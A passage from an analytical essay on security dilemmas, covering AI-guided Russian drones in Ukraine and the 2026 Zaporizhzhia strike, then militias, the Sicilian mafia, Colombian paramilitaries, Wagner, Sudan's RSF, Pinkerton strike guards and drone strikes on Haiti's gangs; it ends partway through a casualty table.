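Drones that send no radio signals are also harder to detect, because many detectors work by picking up those signals. In July 2026, Zakharchenko reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that new Molniya drones with onboard AI might evade these detectors. Ukrainian crews had nonetheless shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026).

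Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes simpler countermeasures in Zaporizhzhia. About 240 miles of anti-drone netting have been put up there, and people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software. President Zelensky has said that Ukraine is also developing self-guiding interceptors.

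### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that has been in combat since February 2025. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR or GUR) said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, and that Russia was using it in the Sumy region. The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* quotes the agency's view that Russia had probably abandoned satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. The agency inferred this motive from the drone's parts, but the explanation is consistent with the earlier steps in the competition.

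UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that a person could take control of the first V2Us through a Ukrainian mobile phone network. According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November had none. Russia seems to have given up the ability to call the drone off at some point in between.

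CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still carried modems in the following two months, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, though it says this is only an inference.

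The later version is a stronger case because it had no modem, so nobody could have approved an attack in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. In some V2U flights, however, the software guided the drone only over the last stretch.

The competition continued after the V2U appeared. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who said the Russians had begun training the V2U to dodge interceptors.

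Russia may not have been the first to let software choose targets. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian drones operating autonomously killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024. If so, Russia could have been copying Ukraine, but the evidence about the V2U drone suggests that Russia designed it in response to jamming.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. A *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August found that software had chosen the drone's final target.

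Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* gives the newspaper's account at length in Romanian. Operators programmed the drone to head for a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its own exact target, most probably propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

Other outlets gave two different accounts of what the AI decided. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* says people programmed the drone to hit that station and the AI chose the exact point of impact. Tom's Hardware also says the software chose an aim point. By contrast, *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, says the AI made the final decision to attack, rather than a human commander. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says people only sent the drone towards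 the area and the AI selected the object.

The drone was an autonomous weapon if the station was only a place to search, but not if people had already chosen the station as the target, just as a drone that follows one marked truck is not. The original account falls between the two, since people chose the station and software chose an object within it. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know what the drone would have done if it had found no tanks. It might have struck the station anyway, or looked for tanks in the next street. From what *The New York Times* reported, the software seems to have had little choice over what to strike, and headlines about a "fully autonomous" drone, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), suggest it had more.

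The technical evidence also has gaps. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026) lists what persuaded the investigators. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Ukrainian officials said its minicomputer held pictures of the terrain and code specifying which kinds of objects to attack.

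A missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a preset route without one, although a drone doing so would not need such a computer. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in the photographs, but the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. A report in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, cites Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, who says these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind if the findings hold.

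These people died because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station and exploded near where they were sheltering below. The software's choice of target did not cause their deaths. Russian operators, not the software, had decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials said the tests had also targeted military recruitment offices. It is unclear why Russia chose petrol stations.

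### How many drones choose their own targets?

Drones that choose their own targets appear to be a small minority, although there seems to be no reliable public estimate of their share. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine typically used AI for single functions, such as navigation or tracking, rather than for the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. More than a year later, Meduza reported that both armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had picked the target.

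Launch figures allow a rough check on how common the AI-equipped drones are. In July 2026 the maker of the interceptors said, according to Interfax-Ukraine, that Russia was launching an average of up to 10 of the new AI-equipped Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia, or at most about 300 a month. If Russia was still launching 2,200 Molniya-2s a month, as in September 2025, about one in seven would have been of the new kind. Their share of all Russian drones would be far smaller, because Russia also flies large numbers of other types. The company's figure covers only one part of the front, though, and the company benefits if the threat looks serious.

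Guidance for the last stretch of flight is much more common. CSIS says that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it. A count of "AI drones" in the war may therefore consist mostly of weapons whose targets a person chose.

### Survival and adaptation

A security dilemma depends on uncertainty about the other side's intentions, and Russia and Ukraine have none. Russia has invaded Ukraine, and Ukraine wants to drive the Russian army out. Each reacts to the other's weapons, which easily meets the first test for a spiral, but any two armies at war will do the same.

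Wartime adaptation explains the sequence better. Soldiers face a problem that is getting people killed, try several solutions and keep the ones that work. An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a spiral. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance for the last stretch of its flight adds $100. Without jamming, both versions hit their targets 40 per cent of the time. Jamming cuts this to 10 per cent for the plain drone and 30 per cent for the guided one.

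| Cost per hit | Enemy does not jam | Enemy jams |
|---|---|---|
| Plain drone | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Guided drone | $1,500 | $2,000 |

An army should buy the guidance if and only if its enemy jams, regardless of whether that enemy has guided drones of its own. If Ukraine gave up all its autonomous drones but kept its jammers, Russia would have almost as much reason to build the V2U as it does now. The build-up therefore fails the third test if the rival gives up only autonomous weapons, and comes closer to passing if the rival also gives up jamming, as with the American case for the Third Offset.

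Even without jamming, some demand for autonomy would remain, because a drone that needs no pilot keeps a soldier out of danger. Antena 3 reports that drone pilots became prime targets as drones came to dominate the battlefield.

The fates of two Russian drone projects also point to wartime adaptation. The drone maker Kronshtadt had promoted swarms since 2021, before the full-scale invasion, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had used them in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya drone began in volunteers' garages and got state money for mass production. CSIS concludes that wartime pressures have done more to bring AI into Russian drones than any grand plan for autonomy. It relied on public documents, Telegram channels and interviews, which are better sources on improvised weapons than on secret programmes.

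Some of Russia's work on military AI would probably have gone ahead without the war, for reasons that include status and industrial policy. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024, and in April 2025 President Putin described AI as decisive for the future of weapons. The war influenced which weapons reached the front and how quickly.

The last two tests are difficult to apply during a war. People in Zaporizhzhia are less safe now that silent drones fly over their city. But cheap drones also inflict heavy losses on attacks with armoured vehicles, which helps whichever side is defending, and Ukraine has mostly been defending. A mutual ban on autonomous targeting would make jamming more effective again, so it would favour the side with the better jammers. If the side with weaker jammers refused the ban, its refusal would be only weak evidence that it was greedy.

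### What other countries have learned

A war could start a security dilemma elsewhere even if it is not one itself. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine this possibility in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a wider study of how smaller wars might lead to catastrophe. The study covers wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as the one in Ukraine. They argue that armies at war develop AI weapons faster than in peacetime, and that the weapons and the knowledge of how to use them then spread. On their account, rivals elsewhere see what works and feel pressure to match it, which makes war between great powers more likely.

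They express the last part as a product of three terms:

P(great-power war) = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a great-power crisis each year and one crisis in ten becomes a war, so the annual risk of war is 0.5 per cent. If lessons from smaller wars raised the instability effect to 1.2, the risk would be 0.6 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues estimate only the direction of the effect, and they think testing weapons in smaller wars is "somewhat likely" to raise it.

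There is good evidence that knowledge has spread. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help each other evade sanctions. Russia has used Iranian Shahed attack drones in Ukraine, and lessons from their use have influenced weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build the same type of drone at a Russian factory.

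Trade in parts is weaker evidence of learning. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. But CSIS examined 705 components that support AI in Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States, which is not a partner in the Russian war effort.

The war in Ukraine would have started a spiral only if a country armed because its rival had learned from the war, so copying among friends does not count either. The two Koreas are a plausible case. If the North Korean workers return from Russia knowing how to mass-produce attack drones, South Korea will have more to fear and may build more drones in response. The agreement to send the workers shows how the North might learn, but it is not evidence of how the South will react. Many armed forces have moved money into autonomous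 systems and defences against drones since the war began, and American officials cite its lessons. This does not by itself show a spiral, because a government can learn from a war without fearing any particular neighbour.

Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but call the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They give three reasons for doubt. Ukraine may show that drones favour defence, which would make other regions more stable. They also cite Scharre's argument that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Finally, arms races do not reliably lead to war, and rivals may simply be modernising in parallel. Kempkey and colleagues add that much of today's spending on autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war, in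 which case it would fail the third test.

The war could also make restraint harder even if no one copies a weapon. Kempkey and colleagues argue that using autonomous weapons in a smaller war helps make them seem normal. In the stag hunt at machine speed, a government keeps people in control only if it is more than about 83 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. If reports from Zaporizhzhia lowered its confidence from 85 to 80 per cent, it would automate. Exaggerated reports of what the drone did could have the same effect, because the government would act on what it believed.

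## Militias, paramilitaries and company guards

People whose government cannot protect them are in much the same position as the states Herz described, because no authority above them will stop an attack. They may join a militia, hire guards or pay one gang to keep the others away. If this makes their neighbours less safe and the neighbours do the same, there is a security dilemma within one country. The government then has to decide whether to suppress the armed groups, tolerate them or pay them.

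Militias and guards are much older than autonomous weapons, so there is a longer record of who paid for them, why, and what they did later.

### When the state collapses

Posen (1993) applied the security dilemma to groups that had to protect themselves after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*. Such groups have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends mainly on how many people will fight and how determined they are. When a group uses speeches and newspapers to hold its members together for defence, it also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbours cannot tell which it intends, so they look at how it behaved the last time nobody restrained it. Posen expected them to assume the worst, because much of this history had passed by word of mouth and politicians were retelling it to win support.

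Attack may also have the advantage over defense. If some of a group's members live in isolated settlements surrounded by another group, their relatives elsewhere may believe that only a quick offensive can save them. A small band with machine guns and mortars can frighten unarmed people out of a town, and political leaders can deny responsibility for the band's actions. Arms depots are another reason to move first, since whoever seizes one can use the weapons immediately. These conditions resemble Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

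Posen found most of these conditions in Croatia in 1990. Nearly 500,000 Serbs and about 200,000 Croats had died in the Second World War, and most of the Serbs were civilians murdered by raiders. In spring 1990 the Croatian government reclassified Croatia's Serbs as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. In August, Serbs in Dalmatia put up armed roadblocks to defend a referendum on cultural autonomy. By October the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces, and Croatia sped up its own preparations. Each side could see its own steps as precautions and the other's as threats.

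In *Former Yugoslavia* (2000), Paul Roe called the use of the security dilemma to explain the Yugoslav wars "for the most part untenable". Roe follows Butterfield in treating the dilemma as a tragic misunderstanding, in which both sides could be safe but don't realise it. In *Misperception and ethnic conflict* (2002), he contrasts this with "required insecurity", where one side can be secure only if the other is not. For example, if Serbs felt safe only under Serbian rule and Croats felt safe only if Croatia kept the same land, better information would not have made both feel safe.

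Roe's example of a misunderstanding is the fighting between Romanians and Hungarians in the Transylvanian city of Tirgu Mures, which lasted three days in March 1990. An estimated six people died and 250 to 300 were seriously injured. The Hungarian minority wanted to restore education in its own language, which the communist government had severely cut back. That government had also presented demands for Hungarian rights as attempts to take Transylvania from Romania, so many Romanians saw the demand for schools as a threat to their identity. The new state was weak and gave neither side a good way to make its intentions clear.

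Roe's later book, *Ethnic Violence and the Societal Security Dilemma*, criticises scholars for lumping very different ethnic conflicts together, and sorts security dilemmas into "tight", "regular" and "loose" ones. The warning is useful, but Croatia may not fit either side of the argument throughout. Roe notes that the first violence there was largely about the constitutional status of the Serbs and who controlled their schools. Secession became an open Serbian aim only afterwards. Guarantees for the minority might have calmed the fears of early 1990, but a year later they could not have satisfied two governments that wanted the same territory.

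### Guards who send thieves next door

Nineteenth-century Sicilian landowners hired armed men because they feared thieves rather than each other, but doing so still made their neighbours less safe. In *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Bandiera (2002) argues that this helped the mafia grow. After Sicily officially abolished feudalism in 1812, the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The barons' private armies broke up, and their guards began to work for anyone who would pay. The companies that policed the countryside usually had fewer than 350 men for the whole island, many of them former bandits. Cattle theft was common, partly because hardly anyone lived on the land.

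Suppose two landowners each have a harvest worth 100, thieves will take 40 in total, and a guard costs 15. If neither landowner has a guard, each loses 20. If only one has a guard, the thieves take all 40 from the other. If both have guards, each still loses 20 to the thieves and has also paid 15 for a guard.

| | B has no guard | B hires a guard |
|---|---|---|
| A has no guard | 80, 80 | 60, 85 |
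| A hires a guard | 85, 60 | 65, 65 |

A is better off by 5 with a guard, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hire guards and each ends up with 65 instead of 80. Bandiera points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The landowners' case passes the fourth test for a spiral, because both end up worse off, and the fifth, because both would gain from a checkable agreement to do without guards. But it fails the third test if the rival is the neighbour, because A wants a guard against thieves even when B has none. B's guard only makes it worse for A to go without one.

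In Bandiera's model, the mafia can also charge more when there are more landowners, up to a limit. Landowners with protection will pay to keep a neighbour unprotected, because thieves will then go to the neighbour instead, so the neighbour has to outbid the other landowners. If the mafia can protect three-quarters of all income from the land, it can collect a quarter of the total income when there are two landowners and half when there are three. When there are four or more, it can collect three-quarters, which is everything it saves from the thieves.

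The mafia also profits from leaving some theft unpunished, because landowners who feel completely safe will not compete for its services. With *n* landowners, it profits most by protecting a share (*n* − 1)/*n* of their income, which is 75 per cent with four landowners and 90 per cent with ten. Bandiera adds that the mafia might even order some of the thefts itself. The landowners would still genuinely fear theft, but the mafia they paid for protection would benefit from keeping them afraid.

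Bandiera tested the model with an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 towns in western Sicily. Prosecutors had reported how active the mafia was in each town, and mayors had described the size of landholdings.

| Mafia activity | Towns with mostly small or medium holdings | Towns with mostly large holdings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 (40%) | 9 (60%) |
| Limited | 5 (9%) | 3 (20%) |
| Medium | 17 (31%) | 3 (20%) |
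| Strong | 11 (20%) | 0 |

The mafia was at least moderately active in about half of the towns where land was divided and a fifth of the others. Mafia activity, scored from 0 to 3, was about 0.7 points higher in towns with divided land, and this gap barely changed when Bandiera allowed for differences between provinces. But divided land alone explained only 6 per cent of the variation between towns, and the data came from the opinions of prosecutors and mayors. Bandiera acknowledges that the data did not allow a rigorous test. Large landowners may also have been better at persuading the government to police their towns, which would produce the same pattern without any competition for guards.

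Other conditions probably mattered too. Across a larger group of 143 Sicilian towns, citrus growing predicts the mafia's presence more reliably than divided land does. Lemons were very profitable, so growers had more to lose to thieves whatever their neighbours did. *When Nation Building Goes South* (Marciante, 2023) finds that the mafia was more likely to develop in towns that the Italian government had repressed during an 1863 campaign against draft evaders. Some Sicilians may therefore have wanted protection from the state as well as from thieves.

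### Votes in Colombia

A government strong enough to suppress a militia may choose to leave it alone. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) argues that some Colombian politicians had an electoral reason to do so.

Fear played a large part in the origins of Colombia's paramilitaries. A 1968 law let private citizens form militias to protect their lives and property. In the early 1980s, drug traffickers and landowners funded armed groups to fight the left-wing guerrillas who were kidnapping them and extorting money from them. The three Castaño brothers, whose father had been killed by the FARC, the largest guerrilla force, became leading organisers. In 1997 Carlos Castaño brought perhaps 90 per cent of the paramilitaries into a national organisation, the AUC, which drove guerrillas out of large areas. By then the paramilitaries' interests went well beyond self-defence,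 and armed groups on both sides took land, extorted money and produced drugs.

The AUC became involved in electoral politics in 2001. Acemoglu and colleagues say as much as a third of the legislature in 2002 and 2006 may have won seats in elections that paramilitaries heavily influenced. They listed the 20 senators whose party lists drew the largest shares of their votes from areas with many paramilitary attacks. By May 2009 the authorities had arrested seven of these senators over alleged paramilitary links and were investigating three more. Courts had convicted two of the seven and acquitted two.

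Acemoglu and colleagues model a governing party that has to decide where to remove militias. In a simplified form, it will remove one from a region if

*γ* + *w*(*θ* − *m*) > 0

Here *γ* is the direct benefit of removing the militia, such as better security and more tax revenue, minus the cost of doing so. *θ* is the share of the region's vote the governing party would win in a free election, *m* is the share it wins under the militia's influence, and *w* is how much it values those votes.

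Suppose the party gets a direct benefit of 10 from removing the militia, and each percentage point of the vote is worth 0.5. If the party would win 40 per cent in a free election but gets 70 per cent with the militia there, it would lose votes worth 15 by removing the militia, so it leaves the militia alone. If it would win 60 per cent in a free election, it would lose votes worth only 5, so it removes the militia. The model therefore predicts that militias will last longest where they support the government in places that would otherwise vote against it.

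The Colombian data broadly fit this prediction. Paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes for President Álvaro Uribe, especially in areas where he would otherwise have done worse. Senators who relied more on votes from paramilitary areas were more likely to support a constitutional change that let Uribe run again. If the government had tolerated paramilitaries only because they fought guerrillas, that would not obviously explain why their survival depended on how a district used to vote.

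Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about treating these correlations as causal. Voters in some areas may have come to prefer parties close to the paramilitaries, although there is separate evidence of coercion and vote-rigging. The researchers also do not claim that Uribe had a formal alliance with the paramilitaries. His government negotiated their demobilisation, and he later extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States.

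The model also suggests why politicians tolerated paramilitaries more easily than guerrillas. The FARC wanted to take over the state, so any government that let it grow would have endangered itself. The paramilitaries had no such ambition, and their political preferences were close to the president's. Fear of the FARC helps explain why the militias existed, and votes help explain where they survived.

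### Deniability and cost

Colombia is one of many countries where governments have worked with militias. *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, 2015) counts more than 200 informal relationships, in which a government supports or uses a militia without giving it official status. Some of these were in countries without a civil war.

Militias can be cheaper than regular troops, particularly if they live off looting, and their members often know the area. They also let a government deny responsibility for violence. Carey and colleagues found that governments were especially likely to have informal links to militias in weak democracies and in countries that received aid from democracies. These governments have to answer to voters or donors. The pattern was stronger where donors found monitoring harder.

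Suppose a government would lose $100 million in aid if donors could prove it had ordered an attack on its opponents. If the chance of proof is 50 per cent when soldiers carry out the attack and 10 per cent when a militia does, using the militia reduces the expected loss from $50 million to $10 million. A government can have this incentive without an armed rival, such as when its opponents are peaceful protesters, so deniability fails the third test for a spiral.

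Carey and colleagues could not observe governments' private reasons, so they inferred the deniability motive from which governments had informal links to militias. Weak democracies may also lack the power to control militias, and donors often give aid to countries with security problems. The data also leave out relationships that stayed secret. The statistics are still evidence against fear of an armed enemy being the only motive, because such fear would not explain why foreign donors' ability to monitor matters.

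### From self-defence to crime in Michoacán

In February 2013, farmers and ranchers in the Mexican state of Michoacán took up arms against the Knights Templar cartel. The cartel had extorted lime and avocado growers, and many residents believed the local police worked for it. Hipólito Mora, a lime grower, and José Manuel Mireles, a doctor, became leaders of the self-defence groups. The groups set up checkpoints and then advanced from town to town, arguing that the cartel would return if it kept a base nearby.

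This case easily passes the first three tests. The groups were reacting to an armed cartel, they had good reason to fear it, and most of their members would probably not have joined without it. But the cartel really was greedy, so neither Roe nor Schweller would call this a security dilemma.

The federal government at first arrested some members of the groups, then largely let them operate. In January 2014 it tried to disarm them, but several people died in a clash with soldiers. Later that month it agreed to let members join an official rural force if they registered their weapons. The government benefited from tolerating the groups because they could identify cartel members and, together with federal troops, were driving the Knights Templar out of its strongholds. It also had little hope of disarming them peacefully while residents still feared the cartel.

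The groups soon became harder to tell apart from the criminals they were fighting. Former Knights Templar joined some of them, and federal officials accused others of taking weapons from a rival cartel. A driver who reached an armed checkpoint could not know whether the men were farmers or gang members. In December 2014, two factions of the self-defence movement fought each other in the town of La Ruana, and eleven people died, including Mora's son. Gunmen killed Mora in 2023.

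Fear explains why the groups formed, but it is a much weaker explanation for why some of them turned to crime. Once a group controlled roads and towns, it could collect the same payments as the cartel. Anyone could claim to be defending a town, so it is difficult to say how many members had criminal aims from the start and how many adopted them later.

### Enforcers who turn on their sponsors

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed militias that the government used against rebels and civilians in Darfur from 2003. President Omar al-Bashir's government made the RSF an official force in 2013 under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a militia commander known as Hemedti. Bashir also valued the RSF as a counterweight to the regular army, whose officers he feared might overthrow him. This motive fails the third test because it was unrelated to the rebels.

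Hemedti, who led the RSF, joined the generals who removed Bashir in April 2019. In 2021 he helped the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seize power from a government that included civilians. By then Hemedti had tens of thousands of fighters and wealth from gold. A plan for a return to civilian rule called for the army to absorb the RSF. The army wanted this done within about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. Both sides moved troops to prepare for a fight. War began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side blamed the other for starting it. By 2025 the war had driven more than ten million people from their homes.

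Russia's Wagner Group was useful to the government partly because mercenary companies were illegal under Russian law and officials could deny any connection with it. From 2014 it fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it recruited tens of thousands of prisoners and fought openly, which made the connection hard to deny.

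On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. They stopped after a deal that Belarus's president helped arrange. Vladimir Putin then said the state had fully funded Wagner and paid it more than 86 billion roubles in a year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny.

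Both conflicts reached a crisis when the sponsor tried to bring the armed group under its control. A commander who hands over his fighters loses his power and protection, and has to trust the sponsor not to arrest or kill him afterwards. But while he keeps them, the sponsor is in danger. This is a security dilemma between the sponsor and the enforcer, even though they began as allies.

Suppose control of the country is worth 100, but fighting over it would reduce that to 70. If the commander has a 40 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 28 to him. The sponsor offers him a post worth 50 if he gives up his fighters. If he thinks the sponsor is 80 per cent likely to keep the promise, the offer is worth 40, and he accepts. If he thinks the chance is only 50 per cent, it is worth 25, and he fights. The offer and his wish for power are the same in both cases, so he fights in the second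 only because he trusts the sponsor less.

The commanders in both cases were also ambitious. Hemedti and Burhan had already taken part in coups, and Prigozhin had spent months trying to get the defence minister and the chief of the general staff dismissed. A deadline made delay more dangerous for each commander, but each already wanted more influence. The security dilemma therefore explains the timing of the fighting better than it explains the whole rivalry.

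### Guards against strikers

In June 1892, Henry Clay Frick, who ran Andrew Carnegie's steel business, surrounded the works at Homestead, Pennsylvania, with a high fence topped with barbed wire. The company's contract with the steelworkers' union was about to expire, and Frick ordered 300 guards from the Pinkerton National Detective Agency, which supplied companies with detectives and armed men. He wrote to the agency that he expected trouble from people trying to stop employees from going back to work on the company's terms.

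The company locked out the workers, who began patrolling the town and the river. On 6 July the Pinkerton agents arrived by barge, and at least ten people were killed in the battle that followed. The agents surrendered, but the governor sent in several thousand state militiamen, who protected the works while the company brought in replacements. The union gave up in November.

Frick's letter shows that he wanted guards so that he could run the works without the union's agreement, which the union depended on being able to prevent. In Roe's terms, their aims were incompatible, because one side could be secure only at the other's expense. Both sides had reason to fear violence, and the fence, the patrols and the barges look like steps in a spiral. But the case does badly on the third test, because a promise by the workers not to carry guns would not have removed Frick's reason for hiring the agents.

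In 1893 Congress barred the federal government from employing anyone who worked for the Pinkerton agency or a similar organisation, but the law left private employers free to hire them. Several states restricted companies from bringing in armed guards from elsewhere. Many large firms also built up their own police forces.

From 1936, a Senate committee under Robert La Follette Jr. investigated how employers used these forces, along with spies and strikebreakers. It found that employers and police had bought about $1.25 million worth of tear gas and sickening gas between 1933 and mid-1937, mostly during strikes or when they expected them. Youngstown Sheet and Tube had eight machine guns, 369 rifles, 190 shotguns and 450 revolvers. Republic Steel had bought more gas than any other buyer in the country, including police forces.

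Steel companies had some reason to fear that workers would occupy their plants, as workers had done at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37. But the unions had no comparable arsenals, so this was not an arms race. Employers also had spies inside many unions, so it is harder to argue that they bought weapons because they were unsure what workers intended.

Comparing steel companies helps to separate fear from profit as motives. In March 1937, United States Steel recognised, without a strike, the same union that was organising workers at its smaller competitors. Republic and Youngstown refused to sign a contract. During the strike that followed, Chicago police killed ten demonstrators near a Republic plant. United States Steel was larger and may have found it easier to afford higher wages, but its decision shows that a company facing this union had an alternative to fighting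 it, and that the weapons protected a way of doing business as well as the plants.

In letters the committee obtained, gas salesmen hoped for bad strikes because strikes would bring in orders. Like the mafia in Bandiera's model, the salesmen earned more when their customers stayed afraid. In 1940 the Senate passed a bill against spies, strikebreakers and private stocks of such weapons, but the House never approved it.

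### What changes with machines

Gangs and militias already fly armed drones, and a company or landowner might prefer a robot guard to a human one because a robot needs no pay. The Sicilian landowners' problem would remain even if guards cost less. If a guard in the earlier example cost 3 instead of 15, a landowner would still do better with one whatever the neighbour did. Both would end up with 77 instead of the 80 they would have without guards, a smaller loss than before but just as hard to avoid.

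However, buyers might not benefit from low costs. In Bandiera's model, protection costs the mafia almost nothing, and its fee depends on what landowners will pay to send thieves elsewhere. A sole supplier of robot guards could set its fee the same way, and it too would profit if some theft continued. If several suppliers competed on price, the fee would fall closer to the cost of the machine. Sicilian gangs seldom competed on price because they settled disputes over territory with violence.

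Drones, like militias, can help whoever uses them deny responsibility for an attack. A common commercial drone carries little evidence of who sent it, and investigators cannot question it as they could a captured militiaman. But its parts and software may provide clues, as Ukrainian specialists have found by taking Russian drones apart.

Politicians in Colombia had a reason to tolerate armed groups that could deliver votes, but this reason applies less easily to autonomous weapons. A drone could frighten people at a polling station, but a politician would still need an organisation that knew the area and could tell people how to vote. The politician would therefore be tolerating the people who own the machines, for much the same reason as if they carried rifles.

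Machines also have no ambitions or fear of punishment, so they would not mutiny over a contract as Wagner did, but their commander might. Prigozhin needed thousands of men to follow him, and any of them could have refused. A commander with a large fleet of autonomous drones would need far fewer people to agree. A government could reduce this danger by keeping the ability to switch the drones off, but the commander would then have the same reason to distrust the government as Hemedti had to distrust the army. Anyone who stole the shutdown codes could also disarm the whole force at once.

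Capturing weapons could matter more than it did in Yugoslavia. A group that seizes a depot gets only the rifles inside, but a group that captures a drone and extracts its software can copy that software onto every compatible drone it owns. Software locks might instead make the captured drone useless, which is hard to do with a rifle. Neighbours would find it difficult to know which had happened. They could also learn less from crowds and speeches, which Posen's groups used to judge each other, because a small group with many drones would not need many committed fighters to be dangerous.

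## Drones and robots used by police, contractors and gangs

People steer nearly all the drones and robots that police forces, contractors and gangs use. Software can fly a drone back when its battery runs low, and some police drones can fly themselves to the address of an emergency call, avoid obstacles and follow a moving car. There is no good evidence that software chose whom to attack in any of the cases below, so these machines are enforcement tools, not autonomous weapons. Their history still shows why people want armed machines for use within their own countries, and whether the users' opponents respond with machines too.

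### Haiti's explosive drones

Gangs took over most of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, after gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. In 2024 they attacked police stations, prisons and the international airport. The gangs remain rivals but routinely unite against the security forces, according to a United Nations document. Truthdig's *Gangs, Drones and US Warships Besiege Haiti* cites a UN estimate that the gangs control 90 per cent of the capital. The finance ministry estimates that they make $60 million to $75 million a year from extorting shipments from the Dominican Republic alone.

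Many residents turned to self-defence groups like those in Michoacán. These groups and crowds of vigilantes killed 676 people in 2025, according to the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN's office in the country. In one attack in May 2025, a coalition of self-defence groups killed at least 55 people, most of them farmers, whom it accused of supporting a gang.

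In March 2025 a coalition of gangs threatened to bring down Haiti's transitional government and seize the whole capital. RTVE's *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé responded by setting up a task force of Haitians and foreign contractors. The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the security firm Blackwater. The task force began attacking gang members with small drones carrying explosives. Diego da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told RTVE that the drones were a last resort for hitting gang members inside strongholds that were very hard to enter.

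The pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) says operators control both the flight and the weapon.

Human Rights Watch compiled data from several sources and found that drones had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, reportedly did not belong to gangs. On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded near a recreation complex where a gang leader was about to hand out presents for his birthday. The explosion killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and one other person with no gang ties.

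The UN's figures allow a comparison between drones and ordinary police raids. BINUH gives casualty totals for all security operations in the last three months of 2025 and separate figures for ground operations. Subtracting the ground figures from the totals leaves the casualties from drones and helicopter gunfire.

| October–December 2025 | Killed | Injured | Casualties with no gang ties |
|---|---|---|---|
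| Ground operations | 498 | 291 | 147 (19%) |
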